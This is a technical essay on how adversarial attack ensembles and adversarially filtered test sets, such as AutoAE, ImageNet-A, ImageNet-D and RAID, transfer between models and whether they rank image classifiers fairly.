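Liu, Peng and Tang ran the experiment under two threat models. One limits the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single colour value and the limit used so far. The other limits the ℓ2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an attacker can change a few values a lot or many values slightly. The pool held 11 candidate attacks, five for ℓ∞ and six for ℓ2, including versions of APGD-CE, APGD-DLR and FAB from AutoAttack. It also included CW, which tries to raise the score of the highest-scoring wrong class above that of the right one, and MultiTargeted, which does this for each wrong class in turn. Each attack had eight possible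 step counts and a single starting point, and the whole ensemble was limited to 1,000 steps.

Liu, Peng and Tang selected attacks for each of two norms using 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images and one development model. Both models came from adversarial training, which teaches a network to correctly classify adversarial examples generated during training. The researchers deliberately chose dated models, ranked 49th and 14th on their leaderboards, to test whether attacks selected on weak defences would work on stronger ones.

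The ℓ∞ ensemble consisted of 32 steps of APGD-CE, 63 of FAB, 160 of APGD-DLR and 378 of MultiTargeted, for a total of 633. By comparison, AutoAttack uses up to 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries. The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 ensembles then attacked 45 leading RobustBench models as of January 2022, including models for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with only the perturbation size limit adjusted. One of the 45, listed 14th in the ℓ2 results, appears to be the ℓ2 development model, which would leave 44 unseen.

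AutoAE scored as low as the existing ensembles or lower on 44 of the 45 models, so its upper bound was at least as tight. On the remaining model, an ensemble built specially for that model scored 62.77% and AutoAE scored 62.79%. On 29 models, AutoAE scored below the "best known" figure on the leaderboard.

The published scores are also enough to calculate Kendall's τ between AutoAE and AutoAttack.

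| Models | Number | Swapped pairs | τ | Largest drop below AutoAttack, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 20 | 1 of 190 | 0.99 | 0.46 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 15 | 0 of 105 | 1 | 3.28 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 5 | 0 of 10 | 1 | 0.07 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 5 | 1 of 10 | 0.80 | 1.44 |

The first ten CIFAR-10 models under ℓ∞ rank in the same order under AutoAE as under AutoAttack, even though two of them differ by only 0.03 points, because their scores drop by similar amounts. Across the 20 models, AutoAE's scores are 0.01 to 0.46 points lower than AutoAttack's, and 0.08 lower on average. The two models that swap places differ by 0.11 points under AutoAttack, or 11 of the 10,000 test images.

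The low τ for ImageNet arises because AutoAttack and AutoAE rank two of the five models in opposite orders, and AutoAttack's order may be wrong. AutoAttack gives the two models 26.24% and 25.32%, while AutoAE gives them 24.80% and 25.00%. Both methods can only overestimate robustness, so AutoAE's lower figures are more accurate. AutoAttack's figure is 1.44 points higher than AutoAE's for the first model but only 0.32 points higher for the second, so AutoAttack ranks the first model above the second.

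### Shared attacks and similar defences

One reason to expect high agreement here, even if selection on one model generally transferred badly, is that AutoAE's ensemble overlaps with AutoAttack. It includes all three AutoAttack components in the ℓ∞ pool. Its fourth member, MultiTargeted, attacks nine wrong classes in turn, as AutoAttack's version of APGD-DLR does. The ensemble is thus close to a shorter AutoAttack with MultiTargeted in place of Square Attack. The τ of 0.99 shows that it can reproduce AutoAttack's ranking, including any mistakes, with a third of the gradient steps.

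The defences are also alike. Most leading entries are variants of adversarial training, and the 20 CIFAR-10 models under ℓ∞ come from only 11 papers, with four models from a single paper.

This similarity helps even a simple attack, which nobody had to select using other models, rank most models much as AutoAttack does. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports scores for 35 defended CIFAR-10 models under both AutoAttack and 100 steps of projected gradient descent. On the 31 models that AutoAttack ranks highest, the two attacks order only 13 of 465 pairs differently, a τ of 0.94. Adding the last four models lowers τ to 0.74. One of the four is Interpolation, the defence by Zhang and Xu whose APGD-CE score was also misleading. It scores 66.72% under projected gradient descent, second of 35 and within 0.03 points of first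 place, but only 36.45% under AutoAttack.

AutoAE's test included no models of this kind because they no longer rank near the top. AutoAE might well have handled them, since three of its four attacks avoid the cross-entropy loss that can fail on overconfident models. But a τ of 0.99 on leading models is only 0.05 higher than the τ of an unselected attack on a similar group, so most of the agreement comes from the models being easy to rank.

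Liu, Cheng and colleagues also tested Adaptive Auto Attack, a procedure that adjusts itself to each model. It starts with random directions, then favours directions similar to those that led to successful attacks. It also stops attacking the images that look hardest to break and uses the saved steps on the rest. With the same settings throughout, it gave all 35 models lower scores than AutoAttack did. It ordered only one of the 595 pairs of models differently from AutoAttack (τ = 0.997), with the four misleading defences included. It agreed with AutoAttack on the pair that AutoAE swapped, though it used a marginally smaller size limit for one of the two models.

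However, not all of these models were unseen. The design used statistics from 16 defences, and 15 of them are also in the test, including three of the four whose robustness projected gradient descent measures inaccurately. The fourth was not used in the design, and the procedure measured its robustness at 34.00%, compared with 34.22% under AutoAttack.

### Attack sequences searched on a substitute model

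In AutoAE, every attack starts from the original image. *Composite Adversarial Attacks* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) instead chains attacks together, so that each one starts from the altered image the previous one produced. If the accumulated change exceeds the limit, the method shrinks it back before the next attack begins. A genetic algorithm searches for the best chain by recombining and mutating the better chains in a population. It scores each chain by how many images it makes the classifier misclassify, with a penalty for every gradient computed. For CIFAR-10, the search used 4,000 training images and took about three GPU-days, which is a strong reason to reuse the resulting chain.

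Mao and colleagues tested transfer using a chain of attacks found on one adversarially trained ResNet-50, a common image network. For ℓ∞, the chain runs MultiTargeted for 50 steps, MultiTargeted again for 25, and CW for 125. They compared this transferred chain with chains searched separately on each target model. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent for seven CIFAR-10 defences.

| Defence | AutoAttack | FAB alone | Transferred chain | Chain searched on the target |
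|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-Adv | 59.53 | 60.12 | 59.45 | 59.38 |
| AdvPT | 54.92 | 55.27 | 54.82 | 54.69 |
| TRADES | 51.28 | 51.70 | 51.19 | 51.10 |
| AdvTrain | 49.25 | 49.81 | 49.18 | 49.18 |
| MMA | 41.44 | 42.47 | 40.87 | 40.69 |
| JEM | 8.15 | 62.71 | 7.47 | 7.28 |
| PCL | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The transferred chain ranks all seven models in the same order as AutoAttack. Seven is a small sample, but these models are more varied than AutoAE's. They include two very weak defences, and FAB alone would have ranked one of them, JEM, first.

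In every setting Mao and colleagues tested, a borrowed chain was nearly as effective as one searched on the target. These settings included three other network architectures, handwritten digits, house numbers and CIFAR-100, and ImageNet with a chain for each norm. In all 19 comparisons with a fixed size limit, the chain searched on the target lowered the score by at most 0.19 points more than the borrowed chain did. On the DenseNet architecture, both chains gave 49.90%. However, Mao and colleagues say that transfer from one defence to another is not guaranteed, and they recommend a pool of strong and diverse attacks as a practical remedy.

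One AutoAE result conflicts with these small differences. Liu, Peng and Tang also built an ensemble on the top-ranked CIFAR-10 model itself, and report that it cut the model's robust accuracy to 46.3%, compared with 66.53% under the ensemble from the older model. A 20-point drop is hard to believe, because the ℓ∞ pool held only five attacks and the older model's ensemble already used four of them. The new ensemble could differ only in its step counts and in the addition of CW, a close relative of MultiTargeted, and the paper gives no details of it. If the older model's ensemble did miss failures on 20% of the images, its ranking of the leading models would mean very little, so an independent rerun would be more useful here than further calculation.

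Chaining attacks can also reveal failures that no single attack finds. Two leading defences in a contest to tell birds from bicycles had close to 100% accuracy against each permitted attack, such as fog, noise or a slight rotation. Chaining three of these attacks reduced both defences' accuracy to near zero. Part of this drop comes from a looser threat model, since the chain is allowed to change the image more than any single attack. Still, an evaluator who selected attacks by their individual results would have had little reason to choose any of them.

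### An attack trained on several defences

Yang, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack*, replaced the fixed update rule of projected gradient descent with a learned one. At each step, a small recurrent network with a memory of earlier steps receives the gradient and outputs a change to the image. Training rewards changes that increase the target model's error and penalises those that differ greatly from what projected gradient descent would produce.

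A rule trained on a few defences may overfit to them, so the training procedure simulates attacks on unseen models. In each round, the method sets aside one of four defences at random and computes an update to the rule from the other three. It then checks how well the updated rule attacks the defence it set aside, and adjusts the rule to do well against both that defence and the other three. Selection therefore accounts for transfer between models, whereas AutoAE and the chain search rely on one model being typical.

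Yang and colleagues then attacked four defences that they had not used in training. The rehearsal helped only slightly. On a defence called Pre-Training, for example, accuracy under attack was 56.74% for the rule trained with rehearsal, 56.81% for a rule trained on the same four models without it, and 56.84% for the best rule trained on a single model.

Plain projected gradient descent had scored 56.77% on Pre-Training in an earlier experiment, also with 20 steps of the same size. If both experiments used the same loss function, the learned rule was only 0.03 points better than projected gradient descent on this unseen defence, and the versions without rehearsal were slightly worse than it. A rule trained on Pre-Training itself reached 56.63%. On a second defence, FastAT, the transferred rule and projected gradient descent tied at 46.69%, while a rule trained on FastAT reached 46.54%. Nearly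 all of the benefit of learning in this experiment was therefore specific to the model the rule was trained on.

The larger test looks better for transfer. With 100 steps, 20 starting points and a method that varies those starting points, the learned rule gave lower scores than AutoAttack on all 12 CIFAR-10 defences, using about a quarter of the forward passes. Four of the 12 were development models. The attack ranked the other eight in the same order as AutoAttack, and training a separate rule for each defence would have changed no score by more than 0.03 points. However, most of the attack's strength comes from the varied starting points, which gave scores only 0.05 to 0.18 points higher on the eight unseen defences when used without the learned rule.

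Yang and colleagues also applied the rule, without further training, to three CIFAR-100 and two ImageNet defences. The scores were 0 to 0.05 points below AutoAttack's. Like AutoAE's tests, these tests used only adversarially trained models, on which several good attacks give nearly the same result.

### How stable are rankings of attacks?

All three methods assume that an attack that does well on the development model will also do well on other models. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, tested this assumption on a much larger collection of attacks, which they built by taking well-known attacks apart and recombining the pieces. All combinations of four loss functions, four optimisers, three ways of weighting the input values, three norms, an optional random start and an optional change of variables give 576 attacks, only eight of which existed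 before.

Sheatsley and colleagues ranked the attacks by plotting the model's accuracy against perturbation size for each one. The lowest accuracy that any of the 576 attacks reached at each size forms a lower envelope, and the smaller the area between an attack's curve and this envelope, the higher the attack ranks. No single attack was best at every size. The researchers then used Spearman's ρ to compare the rankings across seven data sets, three of images and four of phishing sites, network traffic and malware.

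The rankings were fairly consistent when the norm stayed the same but differed substantially when it changed, especially between ℓ∞ and ℓ0, which limits how many values the attacker may change. AutoAE and the chain search avoid this problem by selecting attacks separately for each norm.

Attack rankings agreed more closely across data sets when the data were similar. Under ℓ∞, the ranking for handwritten digits carried over almost perfectly to pictures of clothing in the same format, and the ranking for one network-intrusion data set carried over to another. The CIFAR-10 ranking matched none of the others under any norm. Sheatsley and colleagues suspect this is because CIFAR-10 images have about four times as many input values as the next largest inputs.

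The best attacks on an ordinary model can rank poorly on an adversarially trained one. On handwritten digits under ℓ2, the ten best attacks on the ordinary model had a median rank of 445th out of 576 on the adversarially trained model. That is worse than picking ten attacks at random, which would have given a median rank of about 288th.

Sheatsley and colleagues tested 1,690 statements of the form "this component beats that one under this condition". For only 334 of them, the share of comparisons in which the statement held differed by ten percentage points or more between the ordinary and adversarially trained models. The largest difference concerned the loss function. On CIFAR-10, cross-entropy beat AutoAttack's DLR loss in 96% of comparisons on the adversarially trained model, but in only about half on the ordinary one. One explanation they offer is that the adversarially trained model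 had been trained with cross-entropy, against attacks that also used it. If so, the best choice of attack depends on how the developers trained the model, which an outside evaluator may not know.

These results conflict with AutoAE less than they seem to, because AutoAE selected its attacks on adversarially trained models and tested them on other adversarially trained models. The ranking on digits changed when attacks were moved between models with and without adversarial training. When both models had adversarial training, the chain selected on CIFAR-10 also worked on digits, losing 0.08 points. Unlike a suite cut down to the single best attack, an ensemble can also remain effective when the ranking of its attacks changes a lot. Only one attack has to succeed on each image, and it can be FAB on one model and MultiTargeted on the next.

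Attacks should therefore be selected on development models with the same kind of defence as the models to be tested. Liu, Peng and Tang add that a development model can also be too weak to be informative. If every candidate breaks nearly every image, the greedy rule has almost no basis for choosing between step counts or combinations.

### More development models in 2026

*Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) also builds ensembles greedily. It uses 17 training models and 13 held-out ones, whereas AutoAE had one development model per norm. It draws on minimum-norm attacks, which, like FAB, search for the smallest change that fools the model. An evaluator who knows the smallest successful change for each image can calculate robust accuracy at any size limit without running the attacks again.

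*Adversarial Frontiers* compares its ensembles with AutoAttack using a percentage score that rises with the number of queries allowed. With 4,000 queries, the average score is 97.5 on the 17 models used to choose the ensembles and 97.1 on the 13 held-out models. With 12,000 queries, the averages are 99.5 and 99.3. The lowest score with 4,000 queries is 91.1 among the training models and 92.5 among the held-out ones. A few models are therefore harder for the small ensemble, whether or not they helped to build it, and extra queries remove most of the difference. This is better evidence for transfer than AutoAE's because the 13 models were held out from the start. However, the averages alone are not enough to compute τ, and a few tenths of a point can change the order of the leading models.

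Researchers have changed their methods for selecting attacks more than the evaluation they judge new ensembles against, which is still AutoAttack from 2020. For example, *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), a study of what attackers can learn about a model's training data, measures robustness with AutoAttack's original four components on 1,024 images.

### Why procedures carry over better than frozen inputs

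With a selected attack procedure, the development model influences only the choice of attack. With frozen inputs, it also determines the perturbations themselves. For an attack A, an image x, a development model f and a new model g, the two tests are:

- procedure: compute δ = A(g, x), then check whether g misclassifies x + δ
- frozen input: compute δ = A(f, x), then check whether g misclassifies x + δ

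A frozen input works on both f and g only if they fail at the same point, out of an enormous number of permitted perturbations. A search procedure can work on both even when their weak spots are quite different, because both models can still have gradients that lead towards those spots. Adaptive Auto Attack uses the same procedure on every model but learns the starting directions afresh each time, since the directions that work best vary from model to model. On the Interpolation defence, reversing the learned directions raised the measured robust accuracy from 40.01% to 55.47%.

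Liu, Peng and Tang moved finished adversarial images between three CIFAR-10 defences to measure how much less effective they became. Images that AutoAE computed against Semi-Adv, the model by Carmon and colleagues, left a defence called LBGAT with 70.78% accuracy and MMA with 70.61%. Liu, Cheng and colleagues report accuracies of 52.86% for LBGAT and 41.51% for MMA when AutoAttack attacks each model directly. Accuracy on the transferred images thus overstates LBGAT's robustness by about 18 points and MMA's by 29. LBGAT still ranks above MMA, but the gap between them shrinks from more than 11 points to 0.17.

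The strongest attack when run directly on a model may produce images that transfer poorly to other models. In all six transfers in the same experiment, images from the attack chains of Mao and colleagues fooled the other models less often than AutoAttack's images did, although the chains are the stronger attack when run directly. When Mao and colleagues searched for chains whose images would transfer between architectures, the search favored simple attacks, such as a single FGSM step, over the strong ones it had picked before. A strong attack fits its perturbation closely to the model it is run on, which helps when the attack is rerun on each model but hurts when the same images are reused on all of them.

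## Do inputs that fooled a few models rank other models fairly?

Images saved from an attack on one model can give misleading scores on others, but evaluators still use fixed sets of inputs because reusing them takes little compute. Some evaluators collect unaltered items and keep the ones that some development models fail. Others attack the development models and save the inputs that worked, which may be altered images or, for language models, jailbreak prompts. Either way, the test consists of inputs that other models failed, so a new model's score depends on how many of them it also fails.

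### Selection bias in numbers

Suppose models A and B both score 70% on 1,000 items, so each fails 300, and B fails half of the items A fails. An evaluator who wants a harder test keeps only A's 300 failures. A now scores 0% and B scores 50%, though they are equally good. Filtering with B would have swapped the scores. The evaluator has removed the 150 items A passes and B fails, which would have balanced the comparison.

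Leaving A out of the ranking is easy, since the evaluator knows that A did the filtering. The bias among unseen models is harder to spot. Let s be A's error rate on all items. For an unseen model, let q be its error rate on the items that A fails and r its error rate on the items that A passes. Its error rate on the full test is then:

e = s × q + (1 − s) × r

The filtered test measures only q. An unseen model that scores 75% on the full test fails 250 items. If 200 of those are among A's failures, the model scores 33% on the filtered test, 17 points behind B, although it beats B by five points on the full test. This is most likely to happen to models that share A's architecture or training data, because related models tend to make the same mistakes.

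Selecting inputs with several models changes the bias without removing it. Suppose a third model, C, also scores 70%, any two of the three models share 150 failures, and all three share 90. The table gives scores in per cent.

| Items kept | Number of items | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Those that A fails | 300 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Those that A and B both fail | 150 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
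| Those that A or B fails | 450 | 33 | 33 | 53 |

With two development models, A and B tie, but C leads them by 40 points under one rule and by 20 under the other. The tie at zero is meaningless, because A and B would both score zero even if A were much better. Requiring every development model to fail also shrinks the test with each added model. With three models, only 90 items remain, so a score of 40% has a standard error of about five points.

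A varied group of development models helps when the unseen models resemble all of them about equally, because differences in q then come mostly from ability. If only half the unseen models are close relatives of the development models, the filtered test will rank those relatives too low.

### Photographs that ResNet-50 gets wrong

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, made the ImageNet-A test set by filtering photographs with a single architecture. They downloaded pictures of 200 ImageNet classes from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr, then ran two differently adapted ResNet-50 networks on ten crops of each picture. They deleted a picture if the networks got any crop right, or if either network gave the true class more than 15% confidence. They also kept at most 15 pictures for each type of confusion, such as Persian cat and lynx, and chose the final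 7,500 by hand. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 passed the network filter, 1,452 remained after the 15-picture limit, and 80 were in the final set.

DenseNet-121, which wasn't used in the filtering, classifies about 2% of ImageNet-A correctly. Classifiers usually reach at least 90% accuracy on normal photographs of the same classes, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that people get about 90% of ImageNet-A right. So the failures carry over to at least one other network.

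ImageNet-A may still rank other models unfairly. DenseNet-121's 2% accuracy amounts to 150 of the 7,500 photographs, and its place among similar networks depends on those 150. Like ResNet-50, it is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image, so some of its failures may come from that resemblance. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that better architectures are a promising route to robustness, because changing the architecture raised scores more than most other remedies. Selection bias could explain some of that gain, since architectures less like ResNet-50 would share fewer of its mistakes.

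### ImageNet-D and its four development models

Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) used four models to filter synthetic pictures for *ImageNet-D*. They used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to generate objects from 113 categories combined with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials, such as a backpack in a wheat field. Most of the pictures were easy for CLIP ViT-L/14, a model trained to match pictures with captions, which classified between 94% and 96% of them correctly.

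Zhang and colleagues then kept the images that four development models all got wrong. Three were CLIP models (ViT-L/14, a higher-resolution version of it, and one built on ResNet-50), and the fourth was an ordinary ResNet-50. When they tried between one and eight development models, accuracy on three unseen models fell as the number grew, but more slowly after four. People then checked that the object in each image was recognisable, which left 4,835 images.

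The table compares accuracy, in per cent, on ImageNet, ImageNet-D and ObjectNet. ObjectNet is a set of real photographs in which people varied factors such as the background. ViT stands for vision transformer, an architecture that treats an image as a sequence of patches.

| Unseen model | ImageNet | ObjectNet | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 67.66 | 32.34 | 12.64 |
| ViT-L/16 | 68.67 | 32.70 | 9.27 |
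| CLIP ResNet-101 | 62.48 | 42.89 | 21.96 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 64.06 | 43.67 | 21.61 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 67.95 | 54.87 | 21.90 |
| LLaVA | 79.32 | 76.02 | 49.65 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.77 | 77.57 | 71.96 |

The last two models answer questions about images in words. Their task was easier because Zhang and colleagues gave them only two options, the true category and the wrong category that CLIP ViT-L/14 scored highest. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so LLaVA did no better than guessing. LLaVA is also only partly unseen, because it processes images with a CLIP ViT-L/14 encoder.

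ImageNet-D is clearly hard for models that didn't help to select it, but it's less clear whether it ranks them correctly. The three unseen CLIP models are spread over 12 points on ObjectNet but only 0.35 points on ImageNet-D, less than the standard error of a single score (about 0.6 points). CLIP ViT-B/16 may have lost its lead because it shares more failures with the CLIP models used for filtering, or it may be no better than the other two on this kind of image.

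Zhang and colleagues tested 17 ordinary classifiers, and 34 of the 136 pairs rank in opposite order on ImageNet-D and ImageNet (Kendall's τ = 0.50). Resemblance to a development model can't explain most of this disagreement, because ResNet-152 and ResNet-101 have the two highest ImageNet-D scores of the 17 even though a ResNet-50 helped filter the images. But ImageNet accuracy is a poor reference for robustness. A better check would be to run the same classifiers on the whole pool of generated images and see whether the filtered set ranks them in the same order.

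Zhang and colleagues also applied the filter to ImageNet photographs. On those that the development models all failed, CLIP ViT-B/16 scored 11.09%, LLaVA 41.43% and MiniGPT-4 65.22%. They describe these results as similar to those on ImageNet-D, though each score is 7 to 11 points lower. Some of the difference may come from mislabelled photographs, where correct answers count as failures. LLaVA scored below the 50% that guessing would give, so it chose the wrong answer that CLIP scored highest more often than the right one, which shows that the two models share specific mistakes as well as difficulty with the same pictures.

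### Text questions that a language model filtered

The most direct test of fairness is in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021). Phang, Chen and colleagues used each of 18 pretrained language models to filter the test questions for four tasks, then scored all 18 on every filtered set.

The filter, AFLite, selects questions to delete using a model's internal representations of them, which are lists of numbers, rather than the model's answers. It trains many simple classifiers on random parts of the training data, using only those representations, and deletes the questions that most of the classifiers get right. It repeats the training and deletion until a round deletes few questions. Phang and colleagues trained the models they scored separately from the ones that did the filtering, so a model and its filter shared only a pretrained starting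 point.

Stronger filtering models made the questions harder for nearly every model. In MNLI, one of the tasks, a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, so guessing gets about 33% right. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full test, but none scored above 45% after the strongest model had filtered it.

The order of the models changed with the choice of filter, even when Phang and colleagues excluded the cases in which a model was tested on questions it had been used to filter. With strong filters, every score on MNLI and a similar task fell between about 35% and 45%, where a few questions can change a model's rank by several places. On two common-sense tasks, where scores stayed further above chance, stronger models still tended to rank above weaker ones. Noise near chance level may therefore explain much of the change in rankings.

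Noise doesn't explain how the rankings changed when each model was tested on questions that its own pretrained version had filtered. All but the weakest models fell several places, and none rose. Noise should have moved some of the weak and mid-ranked models up.

Filtering also left a higher share of questions that people disagree about. Five people had labelled each MNLI question, and a label needed at least three votes. The stronger the filtering model, the lower the agreement on the remaining questions. A model's rank on such a set therefore depends partly on how often it matches a narrow majority vote. Phang and colleagues suggest that combining several filtering models might reduce the disadvantage for any one of them, but disputed questions would remain a problem because every filter they tried kept too many.

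The same pattern appears when people write questions to fool a model. In the second and third rounds of ANLI, a harder test in the style of MNLI, the target was a model called RoBERTa-Large. Most of the models that Phang and colleagues tested scored at chance on those rounds, but RoBERTa-Large scored clearly below chance. The data sets of this kind were written against only two of the 18 models, so this is weaker evidence than the filtering experiment.

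### Why saved perturbations carry over unevenly

Computing a perturbation against one model selects inputs much more narrowly than choosing among existing photographs does. A simple approximation shows why such a perturbation can fool one unseen model but not another that is just as fragile.

Let f be the development model and g an unseen one, and let ∇f and ∇g be the gradients of their errors at an image. If no colour value may change by more than ε, the single step that raises f's error most changes every value by ε, up or down according to the sign of ∇f. For small ε, the same step raises g's error by about:

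ε × Σ sign(∇fᵢ) × ∇gᵢ = a × ε × Σ|∇gᵢ|

The term ε × Σ|∇gᵢ| is the increase that a step computed on g itself would achieve. The factor a weights each value by the size of g's gradient there. It is the share of the weight on which the signs of the two gradients agree, minus the share on which they disagree, so it runs from −1 to 1. If two unseen models are equally easy to attack directly, but a is 0.8 for one and 0.1 for the other, the saved image has eight times as much effect on the first.

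Real attacks take many steps, and the gradients change along the way, so this is only a rough guide. But it shows that a fair ranking requires the unseen models to match the development model about equally well, even if none of them matches it closely.

### Image detectors that swap places

In an experiment on detectors of AI-generated images, the effect of an attack varied a great deal from one model to the next. In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) attacked seven detectors, three that use CLIP's image encoder and four convolutional networks. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random generated image a higher score than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and 0 means that every real image scores higher than every generated one. The table shows AUROC for four detectors, named by first author and type, under projected gradient descent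 with a perturbation limit of 16/255.

| Images computed against | Ojha (CLIP) | Koutlis (CLIP) | Corvi (ResNet) | Chen (ConvNeXt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tested detector itself | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Another CLIP detector | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.49 |
| Another ResNet detector | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| The other six detectors together | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.20 |

All four detectors fail when attacked directly. Images made to fool a CLIP detector barely affect Corvi's detector but break Ojha's, while images made to fool a ResNet detector do the reverse. An evaluator with only one of these fixed image sets would report a large difference in robustness between two detectors that are equally vulnerable to direct attack.

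Attacking several detectors at once greatly reduces this problem. In the last row, Eddoubi and colleagues averaged the gradients of the six detectors other than the one under test, and the resulting images fooled detectors of every architecture. The ensemble is therefore far better at exposing failures, but these results can't show whether it ranks detectors well, because the direct scores are all too close to zero to give a meaningful order.

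The choice of attack also affects the order. At a limit of 32/255, Eddoubi and colleagues compared projected gradient descent with CWA, an attack designed to transfer from ensembles. When detectors are ranked by relative fall in AUROC, 4 of the 21 pairs change order between the two attacks, a τ of 0.62. JPEG compression affects the order too. At 16/255 without compression, the CLIP detectors lost between 87% and 98% of their AUROC, and Corvi's lost 87%. After compression, the CLIP detectors lost 45% to 67%, and Corvi's still lost 83%.

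The released RAID set contains 216,000 images computed against all seven detectors, and Eddoubi and colleagues tested it on nine others. At a perturbation limit of 16/255, the relative fall in AUROC ranged from 13% to 81%. The detector DDA had the highest AUROC of the nine on unaltered images, at 0.93, but the second lowest on RAID, at 0.34. DDA may be unusually fragile, or it may happen to share the seven detectors' weaknesses. Attacking each of the nine directly would settle this, but the comparison doesn't include such attacks. Three of the nine lost only 13% to 15%. Random noise within the same limit lowered the AUROC of the original seven detectors by 10% to 16% on average, so those three falls may have little to do with the adversarial part of the perturbation.

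The choice of test images can reverse the ranking of two detectors. The commercial detectors Sightengine and Hive recognised 66% and 60% of 50 generated images. On the RAID versions of those images, Sightengine recognised none and Hive 44%. Eddoubi and colleagues present RAID as a screen that can reveal a weak detector but can't certify a strong one. That use is sound and doesn't require the set to rank detectors.

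### Adversarial training changes which images transfer

Training method is part of the explanation along with architecture, because it also shapes a model's gradients. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, trained 36 architectures on adversarial examples and compared them with normally trained versions. To test transfer, they computed adversarial images on four small networks and tried them on eight large ones, using both versions of each network. The perturbation limit was 16/255. The table gives the large networks' average accuracy in per cent.

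| Images computed against | Ordinary networks | Adversarially trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary small networks | 32.88 | 48.09 |
| Adversarially trained small networks | 26.58 | 13.16 |

Adversarial training appears to improve robustness by 15 points when the test images come from ordinary networks, but to reduce it by 13 points when they come from adversarially trained networks. Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes different networks rely on the same meaningful parts of the picture, such as an ostrich's head and legs, so damage to those parts affects them all.

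Their scores for each network also let us test whether saved images rank networks in the same order as a direct attack. Awad and colleagues attacked each of the eight large adversarially trained networks directly with projected gradient descent at 4/255, and ViT-B/16, the only vision transformer among them, came seventh. The next table shows how ViT-B/16 does on saved images from each small adversarially trained network, and the τ between the rankings from the saved images and the direct attack.

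| Images computed against | Accuracy of ViT-B/16 | Its rank out of 8 | τ with direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 21.50 | 1 | 0.14 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 16.80 | 1 | 0.07 |
| MobileNetV2 | 19.60 | 1 | 0.43 |
| ViT-Tiny | 6.90 | 8 | 0.64 |

The transformer ranks first on each of the three sets of saved images made by attacking convolutional networks, and last on the set made by attacking a small transformer. The values of τ are rough because there are only eight models and the direct attack used a smaller limit than the saved images did. But the difference in limits can't explain the transformer's drop from first to last, because all four sets of saved images used the same limit.

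*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) reports a much larger comparison, with nine attacks and 181 models, using RobustBench's usual perturbation limits of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, images computed against undefended models raised the error of defended models by 2.5 points on average. Images computed against a single defended model raised it by 7 to 9 points, depending on the model. Even on those images, the defended models averaged about 80% accuracy, more than the best model on the leaderboard keeps under direct attack, so the saved images badly overstate robustness.

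Their ImageNet results include a ranking failure. The table gives average error in per cent for 68 undefended and 17 defended models.

| Images | Undefended models | Defended models |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 24.22 | 28.34 |
| Computed against undefended models | 57.43 | 30.04 |
| Computed against a defended model of median robustness | 32.38 | 32.56 |

In the last row, models with no defence look marginally more robust than models with one. Hesse and colleagues found that nearly all undefended ImageNet models drop below 10% under AutoAttack, so a direct attack would separate the two groups. The defended model is better for exposing failures in other defended models, but a suite made only from its images would make defences look useless.

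Choosing the most robust development model available doesn't fix this. Fenaux and colleagues took one CIFAR-10 defence from each tenth of the robustness ranking and attacked all the others with images made using each. For every attack, the correlation between a development model's robustness and the damage its images did was between −0.5 and 0.5.

Awad and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks produced the more damaging images, even for ordinary networks, but Fenaux and colleagues found the opposite by a wide margin. The size limit is a likely reason, since Awad and colleagues allowed perturbations of up to 16/255, four times the ImageNet limit that Fenaux and colleagues used. A perturbation that large can hide or distort the object, which lowers accuracy on almost any model.

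### Weaknesses that a family of defences shares

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, raise the same objection to tests at 16/255 and use 4/255 for their main results. They also test only on images that every compared model classifies correctly before the attack, so differences in clean accuracy can't affect the outcome.

A shared defence mattered more than a shared architecture. When images saved from projected gradient descent attacks were transferred between an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one, they caused errors 0.4% of the time in one direction and 5.6% in the other. Wang and colleagues then compared four adversarially trained classifiers with different architectures. The table gives the percentage of 500 images that each classifier got wrong. The diagonal entries are for attacks made directly on the classifier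 being tested.

| Images computed against | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 32.2 | 1.4 | 8.4 | 3.6 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 6.8 | 14.2 | 7.4 | 5.0 |
| ViT-B | 7.4 | 1.6 | 42.0 | 5.4 |
| Swin-B | 7.0 | 2.2 | 13.6 | 32.4 |

On these classifiers, the saved images caused errors 5.8% of the time on average, compared with 30.2% for direct attacks. Wang and colleagues' conclusion that breaking one defence exposes its whole family is therefore too strong here.

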